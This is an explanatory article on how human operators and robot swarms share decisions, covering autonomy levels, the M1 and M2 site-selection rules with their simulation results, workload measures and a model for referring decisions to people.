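# Shared decision making between human operators and robot collectives

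## What it means for a person and a robot collective to share a decision

A robot collective, or swarm, is a large group of robots that sense and communicate over short distances and act together without a leader. Engineers hope to use collectives in disaster zones, searches for missing people and environmental monitoring, because a group can carry on after some of its members fail. Some collectives can also make choices, such as which of several sites to occupy next. Research on shared decision making deals with how much of a choice the human operator should leave to the robots, and how the operator can change that division while the choice is still open.

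Cody, Roundtree and Adams (2020), in *Human-Collective Collaborative Site Selection*, gave one operator a map showing four collectives of 200 simulated drones each. (They reserve "collective" for groups of 50 or more.) The collectives start 600 metres apart, at the corners of a square, and each explores up to 500 metres from its position, so their search areas overlap. At the start, every collective has four candidate sites, 150, 250 or 350 metres away. Sites have values from 0.7 to 1.0, and each drone measures them with an error of 10%. Each collective must find the highest-valued site within range, move there and start again from the new position. All four do this at the same time, and the operator can intervene or let them continue on their own.

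These drones are more capable than real ones. They fly at a constant 60 km/h for at least an hour, whereas many commercial rotor-wing drones last about 25 minutes, and they exchange messages over 30 metres while moving, which is hard in practice.

### How a collective reaches a choice

Each collective in the scenario faces a best-of-n decision, in which it must find and choose the best of n options, here four. Valentini (2019), in *How robots in a large group make decisions as a whole?*, describes every option by a quality and a cost, and notes that there may be no single best option when quality and cost favor different ones. Cody and colleagues avoid this problem by counting value alone. By their rule, a drone collective chooses wrongly if it takes a nearby site worth 0.9 when a distant one is worth 1.0.

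Drone collectives often choose a near site over a better one farther away, because drones find near sites sooner and can check them more often. This tendency to choose options that are easy to find and assess, regardless of their value, is called environmental bias. A decision is easy when the best site is also the nearest, and difficult when the best site is the farthest.

The drones decide at the hub, a central place they return to between flights. A drone that has found a site estimates its value, flies back and broadcasts its support to nearby drones. The higher the value, the more often it broadcasts. Drones that hear the message may visit the site themselves, then return and broadcast in turn, so support for a good site tends to grow faster than support for a poor one.

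Deliberation ends when support for one site reaches a quorum. In a group of animals, *Collective decision-making in microbes* (2014) explains, a quorum is the number of individuals already committed to one option that leads the rest to follow, rather than the minimum attendance it means in a human meeting. Honeybee scouts that meet about 10 to 15 fellow scouts at a possible nest site go home and signal the swarm to prepare for take-off. The simulated drones use a similar rule, without counting the whole collective. Each drone tracks its last 15 messages, and if all 15 come from drones backing the same site, it commits to that site and begins to commit others. A quorum improves accuracy because several individuals must separately judge an option suitable before the group adopts it, as *Computational model of collective nest selection by ants with heterogeneous acceptance thresholds* (2015)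 notes. However, collecting that many judgements takes time.

No single drone holds the decision at any point in this process. In Valentini's words, a collective choice "can no longer be traced back to any of its individual agents". Zakir, Carletti and colleagues (2026), in *Bio-inspired decision making in robot swarms under biases*, stress a practical advantage of having no central supervisor, which is that the swarm has no single point of failure. But this also makes the swarm harder to direct. An operator with one robot can send an order to the machine that holds the plan. With 200 drones there is no such machine, and commanding each one individually is impractical. Musić and Hirche (2017), in *Control sharing in human-robot team interaction*, set out a standard estimate that one person can manage NT/IT + 1 separate robots, where NT is how long a robot can safely go unattended and IT is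 how long each spell of attention takes. If a robot can go 60 seconds unattended and needs 10 seconds of attention, one person can manage seven robots, compared with the 800 in the scenario.

The operator influences the decision by changing how much support each site has. Cody and colleagues provide three requests, all of which go through the hub because the operator may have no radio link to drones in flight. "Investigate" turns ten uncommitted drones, 5% of the collective, into supporters of a site. "Abandon" withdraws support from a site and makes the collective ignore it. "Decide" commits two drones to a site, and those two commit others until the whole collective moves, but it works only if at least 30% of the collective already supports that site. Other designs let the operator switch the whole swarm to a different behaviour, change its settings, place real or virtual signals in the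 environment, or steer a few selected members. Kolling lists these four methods in *Human-Swarm Interaction* and warns that a swarm tends to settle over time, so an instruction that arrives too early can disturb it.

### Five ways to divide a choice

Musić and Hirche reproduce the engineer Thomas Sheridan's ten-step scale, which runs from "the human executes all actions" to the computer doing everything. For a collective choosing a site, four practical arrangements cover most of that scale. Shared control is a fifth arrangement that the scale does not include.

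At one end, the operator decides everything. Collective I's drones bring back estimates but do not recruit one another. The operator compares the values on the map, builds up support for the preferred site and then issues the decide request. Reaching 30% support takes 60 drones, or six investigate requests if the site starts with none. A single round of choices for all four collectives takes about 28 requests.

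The operator can instead approve a collective's choice. Collective II deliberates, reaches a quorum for a site, and waits for the operator to agree before any robot moves. This keeps a person's judgement in every decision with far less effort from the operator, but if all four collectives finish together, three sit idle.

Under shared control, both push on the same choice at the same time. Collective III's drones are recruiting for one site while the operator adds ten supporters to another, and the outcome depends on both. For continuous tasks such as steering, Musić and Hirche write the combined command as

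u = K_h·u_h + K_a·u_a, with K_h + K_a = I,

where u_h is the human's input, u_a the machine's, and the two K matrices set the weight of each (I is the identity matrix, so the weights add up to one). They also cite a proof that blending two safe inputs in this way can give an unsafe result. It is easy to see how: if the person steers left around a tree and the machine steers right, the average goes into the tree. Site selection has no such fixed weights. Ten extra supporters may start a landslide early in a deliberation and make no difference late in it.

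A collective may also make the decision itself unless the operator overrules it. Collective IV settles on a site and will go there if the operator does nothing. In Sheridan's version of this arrangement, the person has a limited time to veto. The interface of Cody and colleagues has no such timer, but it outlines a site in blue once more than 30% of a collective supports it, and the operator can still issue an abandon request. Overruling a collective in any of these cases depends on the operator looking at the right part of the map.

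The collective can also decide alone, with or without telling the operator afterwards. If it loses contact with the operator, it must either decide alone or stop.

One interface can support several of these arrangements at once. The operator in the scenario might ignore Collective I, nudge II, overrule III and decide for IV, all within the same minute.

### Who can change the division

In adjustable autonomy, the division of decisions between person and machine can change during a task. Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2011, first published 2002), in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, define it as entities varying their own autonomy by transferring control over decisions to others. *A Mini-Review on Mobile Manipulators with Variable Autonomy* (2024) uses the term only for systems in which the human makes the change, while *Human-Robot Interaction via a Joint-Initiative Supervised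 Autonomy (JISA) Framework* (2021) also includes changes made by the system or an outside agent. In this wider sense, there are three kinds of adjustable autonomy, which differ in who makes the change.

In operator-adjusted autonomy, the operator decides when to take control and when to hand it to the machine. For example, an operator who sees Collective III drifting towards a mediocre nearby site can take over. But operators most need to hand over work when they are overloaded, and *Towards Bi-Directional Communication in Human-Swarm Teaming* (2018) warns that delegating at such a moment can be slow and possibly unsafe.

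In system-adjusted autonomy, the machine changes the level of autonomy. Software might estimate from brain activity, heart rate, breathing or eye movements that the operator is overloaded, and let Collectives I and II finish alone. This spares the operator the work of managing autonomy, but Hussein and Abbass (2018), in *Mixed Initiative Systems for Human-Swarm Interaction*, see the machine's authority to delegate as the main drawback. Longo (2026), in *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, adds that operators may not understand why the level of autonomy shifted, and recommends that they be able to see, contest and override each shift.

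Mixed initiative means that either side may propose or make a change. Hussein and Abbass suggest a form in which the machine makes the adjustments under hard time limits and the operator makes them otherwise. *Collaboration in Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) describes MICAH, a framework that bases such adjustments on indicators of the mission, the interaction, its complexity, the automation and the human. Musić and Hirche use "mixed initiative" for blended inputs, which is shared control, so the term's meaning needs checking in each paper.

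Transferring a decision has drawbacks, whoever initiates the transfer. Scerri and colleagues weigh the better decision a person might make against the interruption and the chance that the person never answers. They plan a sequence of steps in advance, in which the machine tries to decide, delays the joint task to gain time if it cannot, and only then hands the decision to the human. According to *HECTOR* (2026), when and how operators should step in is still a central bottleneck in human-swarm collaboration.

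### What researchers measure

Success rate is the share of decisions in which the collective chose the best available option. Cody and colleagues define decision time as running from the start of a decision until the collective finishes moving to the chosen site, so it includes the flight. At 60 km/h, flying to a site 350 metres away takes about 12 seconds longer than flying to one 150 metres away, however quickly the drones agreed.

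Operator influence, or how far a person's input can change what the collective does, is harder to measure. Cody and colleagues count requests per decision per minute and interventions, which are orders to abandon a site that at least 10% of the collective already supports. Both measure what the operator did. To learn whether those actions changed the decision, an experimenter also needs to know what the collective would have chosen alone.

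Workload is the mental effort a task demands. The usual instrument is the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire that Sandra Hart developed at NASA's Ames Research Center in the 1980s. The operator rates six things on scales that convert to 0–100: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, own performance, effort and frustration. Then, following NASA's manual, the operator goes through all 15 possible pairs of these and picks the one in each pair that contributed more to the workload. The number of times a scale wins, from 0 to 5, is its weight, and the overall score is the weighted sum divided by 15. Take an operator who gives these invented answers:

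| Scale | Rating | Weight | Rating × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 80 | 5 | 400 |
| Time pressure | 70 | 4 | 280 |
| Effort | 60 | 3 | 180 |
| Frustration | 40 | 2 | 80 |
| Own performance | 30 | 1 | 30 |
| Physical demand | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 15 | 970 |

The score is 970/15, or about 65. Cody and colleagues collected it once after each twenty-minute trial, and a single score can miss a short period of severe overload.

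Situational awareness is how well the operator perceives, understands and can predict what is happening, a definition that IEEE's *Situational Awareness* traces to a 1995 paper by the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley. Cody and colleagues tested all three levels by asking operators questions about once a minute. They tested perception with "Which collective is investigating Target 1?", understanding with "Which target is the best choice for Collective III?", and prediction with "Which collective will make the next decision?" Hussein and Abbass note that such questions do not work in real missions, because they interrupt the job and nobody knows the right answers beforehand. Transparency, a related property of the interface, is how well the display lets the operator see what a collective is doing, why, and what it will do next.

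Improving one of these measures often worsens another. Waiting for more support can make a choice more accurate but always makes it slower. *Mediating Human-Swarm Interactions Through a Robot Helper* (2026) reports that direct control gives people guiding swarms the most authority but also raises mental demand. Giving the robots more autonomy lowers the operator's workload, but Musić and Hirche warn that it also reduces awareness, which becomes dangerous when the automation fails and the operator reacts late. Kolling partly disagrees, noting that autonomy can also increase awareness. Operators with too little to do become onlookers and lose the ability to correct failures, so very low workload is not a safe goal either.

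Averages can also hide a conflict. *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, 2005) describes an experiment in which one person supervised four unmanned aircraft. The most automated setting did best on several measures but led to more friendly targets being destroyed by mistake.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Simulations without a person show how a collective behaves on its own. The experimenter sets the value of every site, so they know the right answer and can easily run thousands of decisions, but the results depend on how accurately the simulation models real drones.

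Mathematical models are more general. Valentini values them because designers can study a decision rule under many assumptions without slow simulations or robot trials. The models' accuracy depends on what they include. When Zakir and colleagues compared models with simulated swarms, the simplest equations matched the swarms only in broad outline, while those that included the robots' separate phases of exploring and broadcasting matched closely. The team also ran experiments with 50 small physical robots. Models of the operator are more speculative, because people vary more than robots do.

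Only experiments with people measure workload and awareness directly, but they are limited by who takes part and for how long. The 28 operators in Cody and colleagues' study came from a university campus and its surroundings, were mostly between 18 and 30, and had five minutes of practice before each trial. An emergency coordinator with years of training might do better, or trust the drones less.

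Field exercises involve weather, flat batteries and lost radio links. Mobility Engineering's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100 Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles* summarises one such exercise, in which one person supervised about 100 vehicles. These exercises are expensive and hard to repeat, and often nobody can say afterwards which choice would have been best.

Reviews of law and ethics identify conditions that experiments leave out, though they don't measure performance. For example, Longo asks what happens if an employer later uses an operator's heart and brain readings to decide on promotions.

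## Simulations of collectives that decide without a person

In the first of two experiments, Cody and colleagues ran their four collectives of 200 drones without a human operator and compared two decision rules. The original model, M1, imitates the way honeybee swarms choose a nest site. *A Design Pattern for Decentralised Decision Making* (Reina, Valentini and colleagues, 2015) had already turned this behaviour into a rule simple enough for robots. The bias-reducing model, M2, adds two mechanisms that should stop a collective from choosing a mediocre site just because it is close. Cody's doctoral dissertation, *Discrete Consensus Decisions in Human-Collective Teams* (2018), had set out this extension.

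### The original model, step by step

A drone following M1 either supports one site or is uncommitted, and it is either in the hub or out flying. Drones exchange messages only in the hub. At the start, all 200 are uncommitted, and most fly out to search at random. A drone that finds a site returns supporting it, while one that finds nothing eventually returns uncommitted.

Supporters then recruit uncommitted drones, which check the site themselves before recruiting others. A supporter that hears from a supporter of a rival site may drop its own choice and go back to searching. Engineers call this cross-inhibition, and honeybees do something similar with a "stop signal". Supporters also keep flying back to measure their site again, and may abandon it when they do.

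For a site i with value v_i and N_i supporters in a collective of N drones, the probabilities are:

- recruitment of an uncommitted drone to i: v_i · N_i/N
- inhibition of a supporter of i: the sum of v_j · N_j/N over all rival sites j
- abandonment of i by a supporter: α/v_i, where α is a constant

Suppose 40 of the 200 drones support a site worth 0.9 and 20 support a site worth 0.7. At each step, an uncommitted drone has an 18% chance of joining the better site and a 7% chance of joining the other. Supporters of the worse site have an 18% chance of losing their opinion, and supporters of the better site have a 7% chance. The stronger group is therefore more likely both to recruit drones and to make its rivals lose their opinion, which is how a collective breaks a tie between two equally good sites.

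Drones abandon a site worth 0.7 about 1.4 times as often as a site worth 1.0. A collective that has found only poor sites therefore takes longer to decide, and may find a better one in the meantime. (Cody and colleagues give the abandonment rate α as 5% per metre flown, which cannot be right as printed, because almost no drone would still support its site after a 300-metre round trip.)

Reina and colleagues compress the whole process into one equation for x_i, the share of the collective that supports site i, with u as the uncommitted share:

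dx_i/dt = γ_i·u − α_i·x_i + ρ_i·x_i·u − x_i·Σ_{j≠i} σ_j·x_j

The four terms stand for discovery, abandonment, recruitment and inhibition, and each Greek letter is a rate that can depend on the site's value. The recruitment and inhibition terms each multiply two shares, because both processes require two robots to meet. Support therefore builds slowly at first and then quickly.

The rule works well when distance plays no part. Reina and colleagues first tested it on robots that could all reach one another and had only two options. When the options differed in value by more than 15%, all but the smallest groups, which had ten robots, chose correctly at least 90% of the time. Decision time grew roughly as the number of robots to the power 0.2, so ten times as many robots took about 1.6 times as long.

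### From agreement to action

Many simulations end when most of the robots agree, because the experimenter can count them. In M1 and M2 the drones must detect the agreement themselves, using the quorum rule of 15 matching messages in a row.

This test is hard to pass. If 80% of the messages in the hub back one site and they reach a drone in random order, the chance that any given 15 in a row all back that site is 0.8^15, or about 3.5%. The chance is 46% if 95% of the messages back the site, and about 1 in 33,000 if half do. A drone also clears its record whenever it changes state, so all 15 messages must arrive during a single stay in the hub.

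A drone that has detected a quorum stays in the hub to commit the others, so one detection can end deliberation for the whole collective. A committed drone that detects a further quorum starts to prepare for departure, and it leaves after a third quorum or after waiting through 15 message intervals in silence. The drones then fly to the chosen site, which becomes the new hub. After one more quorum there, they become uncommitted and start the next decision. Cody and colleagues report from earlier work that these steps let a collective stop deliberating without losing accuracy.

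### Why a nearer site can beat a better one

In one difficult decision, a site worth 1.0 lies 350 metres from the hub and a site worth 0.7 lies 150 metres away, and each has the support of 10% of the collective. On value alone, the better site recruits more strongly, at 1.0 × 0.10 = 0.10 against 0.7 × 0.10 = 0.07. But supporters recruit only while they are in the hub, and at 60 km/h the round trip takes 42 seconds to the far site and 18 seconds to the near one. The far site's supporters therefore return only 150/350, or 0.43, times as often, which reduces its recruitment strength to about 0.043, relative to 0.07 for the near site. The worse site recruits faster, and its lead grows because every new supporter adds to N_i.

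This calculation leaves out the time drones spend in the hub. In M1, about a tenth of the drones are there, which implies a stay of three or four seconds between trips. Including this time narrows the gap only slightly, to about 0.047 against 0.07.

It also leaves out discovery, which favours the near site as well. Cody and colleagues simulated the drones' search 50 times and fitted a curve to how easily they found a site at distance d:

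g(d) = 0.058 · e^(−0.29d) / d

These constants make sense only if d is in hundreds of metres. Read that way, a drone is about four times as likely to come across a site at 150 metres as one at 350 metres. The probability of discovery is v·g(d), so drones discover the near site worth 0.7 about 2.9 times as often as the far site worth 1.0. (The 2020 preprint prints the value v a second time inside g(d), whereas Reina and colleagues count it once. With the extra v the ratio would be 2.0, so the near site keeps its head start either way.)

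Reina and colleagues had avoided the travel penalty. In their simulation with distances, every robot stayed away from home for an average of about 1,000 seconds, moving at one centimetre per second, whichever site it supported. Travel time then made almost no difference, and near sites had an advantage only because robots discovered them sooner. When 500 robots chose between a site worth 0.7 at 1.5 metres and a site worth 1.0 at 2.5 metres, the swarm settled on the better, farther one. The drawback is that robots with short trips waste most of their time away. In the version of M1 that Cody and colleagues built, a drone stays away only as long as its trip takes, which is faster but brings the penalty back.

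Tests that place every site equally far from the start would miss this weakness. *A Geometry-Sensitive Quorum Sensing Algorithm for the Best-of-N Site Selection Problem* (2022) points out that many models of site selection, for both insects and swarms, have been tested only on such layouts.

### What the bias-reducing model adds

M2's first addition changes how often supporters send messages. Each supporter of site i recruits and inhibits at a rate multiplied by

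M_i = d_i/d_min,

where d_i is the distance to its site and d_min is the shortest distance to any site. In the example, the far site's supporters get a multiplier of 350/150, or 2.33, which exactly cancels their lower rate of return. The comparison becomes 0.10 against 0.07, and the better site wins.

The second addition is a delay before a drone may recruit. A drone that has just reassessed a near site waits in the hub, where supporters of other sites can inhibit it but it can't yet recruit. Its probability of leaving this state at each step is

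P = v_i/(τ_max − τ_i),

where τ_i is the round-trip time to its site and τ_max the round-trip time to a site at the maximum distance. Taking 350 metres as the maximum, a drone back from a site worth 1.0 at 150 metres waits 42 − 18 = 24 seconds on average, so it begins recruiting at the moment it would have returned from the far site. If the near site is worth only 0.7, the average wait is 34 seconds. A drone back from the farthest site does not wait at all.

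A similar delay follows a first discovery. Here the wait depends on the difference between 1/g(d_max) and 1/g(d_i), roughly the extra time that drones would have needed to find a site at the maximum distance. This keeps an early find nearby from gathering a large following before anyone has looked farther out. (The preprint states that g(d_i) is smaller than g(d_max). It must be larger, since near sites are easier to find, and the formula works only that way round.)

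Together, the two additions could overcorrect. Suppose the site worth 1.0 is now near and the site worth 0.7 is far, which makes the decision easy. With the delay, supporters of both sites spend 42 seconds between spells of recruiting. The far site's supporters still have their multiplier of 2.33, which gives 0.7 × 2.33 = 1.63 against 1.0 for the near site. By this arithmetic, M2 would get easy decisions wrong, but it got most of them right in the simulations. The arithmetic therefore shows the direction of each addition's effect but can't predict the outcome.

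M2 also needs more information than M1. Every drone has to know the shortest and longest possible site distances, which either the designer sets or the drones learn.

### What happened in the simulations

Cody and colleagues generated 28 trials of twelve decisions each and ran every trial ten times with each model, for about 3,360 decisions per model. One half of each trial began with the best site nearest to every hub, and the other half began with it farthest away. After a collective's first move, its next decision was easy or difficult depending on where it had moved.

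| | M1 | M2 |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate, all decisions | 52.1% | 74.6% |
| Success rate, easy decisions | 70.5% | 76.7% |
| Success rate, difficult decisions | 6.8% | 64.0% |
| Mean decision time, all decisions | 2.46 min | 4.79 min |
| Mean decision time, easy decisions | 2.18 min | 4.17 min |
| Mean decision time, difficult decisions | 3.20 min | 5.77 min |

M1 succeeded in 6.8% of difficult decisions, much worse than the 25% expected from picking one of the four sites at random. Collectives using M1 often rushed to a poor site nearby even after some of their drones had found the best one.

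Cody and colleagues describe M2 as 57% more accurate than M1 on difficult decisions, and the journal version of their study, *Human-Collective Collaborative Target Selection* (2021), repeats the figure. The difference is actually 57 percentage points, and M2 was right more than nine times as often as M1. The gap between the overall success rates is much smaller because it depends on the mix of decisions. If exactly half were difficult, the rates in the table would give an overall success rate of 39% for M1 and 70% for M2.

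M2 was more accurate but took about two minutes longer on an easy decision and two and a half minutes longer on a difficult one. Most of the extra time goes into deliberation, including M2's intentional delays. Longer flights explain very little of it, since the flight to a site 350 metres away takes only 21 seconds.

Which model is better therefore depends on how much harm a mistake does. M1 is less accurate than M2 but decides much faster, so when half the decisions are difficult, both would make about eight and a half correct choices per hour. M1 would also make nearly fourteen wrong choices per hour, and M2 fewer than four. M1 might do well enough for a collective that can easily leave a bad site, but M2 would be better for choosing where to set up a radio relay for a rescue team.

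On easy decisions, slower choices tended to be worse under both models (the correlation between time and success was −0.37 for M1 and −0.44 for M2), probably because a slow decision meant that a rival site had gathered support. On difficult decisions, slower choices tended to be better under M1 (a correlation of +0.44), because the far site's supporters had more chance to return and communicate their support.

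Leaf and Adams (2022), in *Measuring Resilience in Collective Robotic Algorithms*, tested the two models again with 100, 300 and 500 simulated robots. Four sites lay 250 to 400 metres from the hub, and a run counted as a failure if the collective chose any site but the best or reached no agreement within 100,000 steps. Across the three group sizes, the success rates were:

| Position of the best site | M1 | M2 |
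|---|---|---|
| Nearest | 90–100% | 72–100% |
| Second nearest | 60–94% | 62–90% |
| Farthest | 0–8% | 52–88% |

The second study shows that the result holds with a different group size and layout, though the study is not an independent check because Adams worked on both. It also suggests that M2 loses some accuracy when the best site is the nearest one, as expected of a rule that holds back supporters of near sites.

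Leaf and Adams then removed a quarter or half of the robots partway through a decision. Accuracy hardly changed, because removing robots at random left each site's share of support about the same. When the best site was farthest away, M1 was right in 12% of runs that began with 100 robots and in none that began with 500. M2's accuracy rose from 58% to more than 80% between the same starting sizes. Chance has less effect on a larger collective, so the collective follows its rule more consistently, even when the rule leads to the wrong site. Leaf and Adams conclude that resilience is of little use in a collective that usually chooses badly.

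### Biased information, stubborn robots and uninformed ones

Distance is only one source of bias. Zakir and colleagues consider three others: robots that never change their opinion, robots that occasionally rely on their own reading instead of their neighbours, and messages that an attacker has altered in transit. They show that the same mathematical model describes all three. Each time a robot updates its opinion, it uses information from its peers with probability 1 − η and other information with probability η. This other information may be biased towards the better or the worse option.

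The team compared two ways of handling a conflicting message. In direct switching, the robot copies the opinion it hears. In cross-inhibition, which M1 also uses, the robot becomes uncommitted and adopts an opinion only when it hears another message. Direct switching reliably found the best option without outside influence, but under outside influence swarms using it often got stuck between the two options. Swarms using cross-inhibition decided faster and stayed more cohesive under a wide range of biases. Twenty-four runs with the 50 physical robots followed the same trends, apart from small deviations near full agreement, which the team attributes to robots getting stuck at the edge of the arena.

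This seems to conflict with M1's 6.8%, since M1 uses cross-inhibition and still failed. The results differ because the options in these experiments were the colours of floor tiles in a single small arena, so supporters of the better option didn't have to travel farther than their rivals. Cross-inhibition can break a deadlock, but it can't make up for supporters being away from the hub more often than their rivals.

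Stubborn robots are not always harmful. Cody and colleagues cite a study in which a few of them, or a small chance of spontaneous opinion changes, helped a swarm choose between two options when the better one changed partway through. Without such dissent, a swarm that has agreed has no robots left supporting the alternative. An operator who orders ten drones to support a site has a similar outside influence, which can also push the swarm towards the better or the worse site.

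Robots with no preference can also affect the outcome. *Stabilizing Role of Uninformed Participants in Collective Decision Making* (Colombo, Eyrea Irazú and colleagues, 2026) models a group that moves together while some informed members pull in one direction and others in another. The uninformed members damp the group's swings without favouring either side. When the two directions are close, the group settles on a heading in between. As the directions move apart, the compromise eventually breaks down and the group can swing to one side. The uninformed members delay this, but they do not change the level of disagreement at which compromise becomes impossible. In one simulation of 30 members, in two clusters joined by a single link, the uninformed members quickly eased the tension between the clusters.

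That stability may be useful to a swarm choosing a heading, but it is less clearly useful to a collective choosing a site, because a point halfway between two sites may be an empty field. The uncommitted drones in M1 also have a different role, since they are the pool of recruits for every site.

### What a simulation cannot say about the operator

M1's poor record suggests that an operator would need to step in on difficult decisions, while M2's record suggests that stepping in would matter less. The simulations don't show whether a person could do so. With M1, the operator would have about three minutes on average to notice that one of four collectives was gathering support for the wrong site. With M2, there would be almost six minutes, but an impatient operator might use that time to force an early decision, or might turn to another collective and forget this one.

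Simulated drones do not get tired, misread a map or lose trust in a collective after one bad choice. A researcher can also simulate the operator, as in a later honeybee simulation that tests how much influence a person should have, but a simulated operator behaves as its programmer assumed. To find out what people do with these two models, Cody and colleagues had to test them with 28 people using the map.

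## Mathematical models of when to hand a decision to a person

An operator who supervises four collectives cannot study all of them closely at once, and tends to make more mistakes as the decisions pile up. The operator, a designer or a piece of software therefore has to choose which decisions the operator should make and when. This choice can be stated as an optimisation problem in which each open decision has some chance of going wrong if the machine makes it, the operator's accuracy falls with every extra decision, and the aim is to minimise the expected loss from mistakes. Engineers have solved several versions of the problem, but for radar displays, office software and small teams of robots rather than for collectives.

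### How many robots one person can serve

The simplest models estimate only fan-out, the number of robots one person can operate at the same time. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out* (2004), estimated it by dividing the time a robot stays active on its own by the time each interaction takes, much as in the NT/IT + 1 estimate that Musić and Hirche quote.

*Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) recounts that people directing simulated robots in a search task gained little from having more than about eight robots. Olsen and Wood suspected that this limit depends heavily on the task. The paper's own experiments, which used robots without any autonomy, included tasks that showed no such limit.

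Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Fan-Out Revisited*, tested the two most common formulas and found that both overestimate how many robots one person can manage. The formulas use a single neglect time, which doesn't distinguish how long a robot can work alone from how long the operator thinks it can. For a robot that can work alone for 60 seconds and needs 10 seconds of attention, the standard estimate is seven robots per person. If the operator thinks it can work alone for only 30 seconds, the estimate falls to four. If the operator thinks it can work alone for 90 seconds, the robot sits idle for the last 30. The robot's ability therefore sets only an upper limit, and the actual number falls further below that limit as the operator's judgment of the robot gets worse.

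Fan-out assumes that every robot needs the same amount of the operator's time. But a collective heading for the best site needs no attention, while one heading for a mediocre site nearby needs a lot. A more useful model would account for this difference.

### Which decisions to refer

*Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams* (Kaza, Le Ny and Mahajan, 2025) shows how to choose which cases in a batch to refer to a person. Each case is a yes-or-no question, such as whether an object on a radar screen is hostile. Software examines all the cases, decides some itself and refers the rest to a person, who examines them afresh and makes the final decision.

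For each case, the software calculates a belief p, the probability that the answer is yes given the data. If 20% of objects are hostile, and the data on one object are 2.7 times as likely if it is hostile as if it is harmless, Bayes' rule gives a p of about 0.4 that it is hostile.

Two rates describe the person's accuracy. The hit rate T(w) is the share of true yes cases that the person recognises, and the false-alarm rate F(w) is the share of true no cases that the person wrongly calls yes. Both depend on the load w, the number of cases the software refers to them. As w rises, the hit rate usually falls and the false-alarm rate usually rises.

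If correct answers cost nothing, the expected cost of a case is:

- for the machine: the smaller of (1 − p)·c_fa and p·c_miss
- for the person: c_ref + (1 − p)·F(w)·c_fa + p·(1 − T(w))·c_miss

Here c_fa is the cost of a false alarm, c_miss the cost of a miss and c_ref the cost of taking up the person's time. The machine has two possible costs because it can answer yes and risk a false alarm, or answer no and risk a miss. The referral index R(p, w) is the machine's cost minus the person's, so referring the case should lower the cost when the index is positive.

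Suppose a designer applied this to the four collectives to judge whether each was heading for the wrong site. A false alarm overrules a good choice, for a loss of 8. A miss lets a bad choice go ahead, for a loss of 12. Each referral adds a loss of 0.5. For Collective I, p is 0.4, so the expected loss is 4.8 whichever way the software answers (0.6 × 8 or 0.4 × 12). Referring the decision to a fresh operator with 90% hits and 10% false alarms gives an expected loss of 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.1 × 8 + 0.4 × 0.1 × 12 = 1.46, so the index is 3.34. With an overloaded operator, at 60% hits and 40% false alarms, the expected loss is 4.34 and the index is only 0.46.

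For Collective IV, p is 0.05. Letting the collective proceed has an expected loss of 0.6. Handing the decision to even a fresh operator would have an expected loss of 1.32, mainly because the operator sometimes overrules a good choice. The index is −0.72, so the software does not hand the decision over.

Kaza and colleagues prove that, for a given w, the software should refer the w cases with the highest indices. The total cost of a batch equals the cost if the machine decided everything, minus the indices of the referred cases. The machine-only cost is the same whichever cases are referred, so referring the w cases with the highest indices gives the lowest total. Because the indices change with w, the software repeats the ranking for every permitted w and picks the w with the lowest total cost. For 20 cases, this takes at most 21 rankings instead of a comparison of all 1,048,576 possible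 subsets.

The search over w matters because each extra case makes the operator less accurate on all the others. In the next table, each additional case lowers the operator's accuracy by ten points on both rates. The beliefs for Collectives II and III are 0.3 and 0.6.

| Cases referred | Hits / false alarms | I | II | III | IV | Saving from the top w |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% / 10% | 3.34 | 2.18 | 1.66 | −0.72 | 3.34 |
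| 2 | 80% / 20% | 2.38 | 1.26 | 0.62 | −1.54 | 3.64 |
| 3 | 70% / 30% | 1.42 | 0.34 | −0.42 | −2.36 | 1.34 |
| 4 | 60% / 40% | 0.46 | −0.58 | −1.46 | −3.18 | −4.76 |

The best plan is to refer Collectives I and II to the operator. If Collective III were the only case, a fresh operator would improve on the software there too, but referring all three cuts the total saving from 3.64 to 1.34.

### The radar-screen experiment

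The model needs only people's hit and false-alarm rates at each load, not a theory of how they think. Kaza and colleagues measured these rates with a simulated radar screen. Participants clicked on each object, read its speed, altitude, origin and other details, and followed a decision tree to label it hostile or non-hostile. Following the tree perfectly gives a hit rate of 87% and a false-alarm rate of 4.6%.

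The first experiment had 28 participants, and the team used data from the 18 who completed at least 55% of their tasks. Each did 24 two-minute rounds with 6, 9, 12 or 15 objects. The measured hit and false-alarm rates were within 0.1 of those predicted by a very simple model, in which a person needs 12 seconds per object, finishes at most ten, and leaves the rest to chance. The model includes chance because the system labelled unfinished objects more or less by coin toss. For someone with 15 objects, it predicts about 75% hits and 20% false alarms. Accuracy therefore seems to have fallen more because people ran out of time than because they judged badly.

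The second experiment compared two referral policies. Of 15 new participants, 14 gave usable data. In each of 24 rounds, the software sorted 30 objects with a cruder decision tree (81% hits, 18% false alarms) and referred some to the participant. In half of the rounds it used the referral index and rarely referred more than nine objects. In the other half it used a "blind" policy that always referred seven objects at random, because seven was the best fixed number given the average accuracy of the person and the machine. The penalties for mistakes were again 8 and 12, and there was no penalty for referrals.

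The index policy had the lower cost (paired t = 25.61, p = 1.6 × 10⁻¹²). Kaza and colleagues report test statistics rather than a percentage saved. Dividing the t-statistic by the square root of 14, the number of participants, gives a standardised effect of about 6.8, where psychologists usually call 0.8 large. This means the advantage was very consistent across participants, but it doesn't show how large the saving was. Under both policies the software decided about three-quarters of the objects itself, and that part of the cost did not depend on the participant's skill, which probably kept the differences between people small.

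The team also ran what it calls a worst-case comparison, which gave t = 4.99 (p = 0.0002) and an effect size of about 1.3. As printed, this comparison adds one standard deviation to the blind policy's cost and subtracts one from the index policy's. Both adjustments favour the index policy, so the test adds little evidence.

In the team's simulations, the index policy cost at least 15% less than the blind one in all 25 random combinations of accuracy and cost, with 2,000 batches each. A third policy, which always referred the same number of cases but chose them by index, did almost as well, so choosing the right cases mattered more in these simulations than adjusting how many to refer. The blind policy is a weak comparison because it ignores everything the software has learned about each case. A simple rule such as "refer whatever the software is least sure about" would have been a harder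 test.

### What to do if the person does not answer

The referral index is based on the assumption that the person will respond. Scerri and colleagues developed their approach after building Electric Elves, a system whose users often didn't respond. A research group at the University of Southern California used it for more than six months. Each member had a software assistant named Friday that could reschedule meetings, order meals and volunteer its user for presentations.

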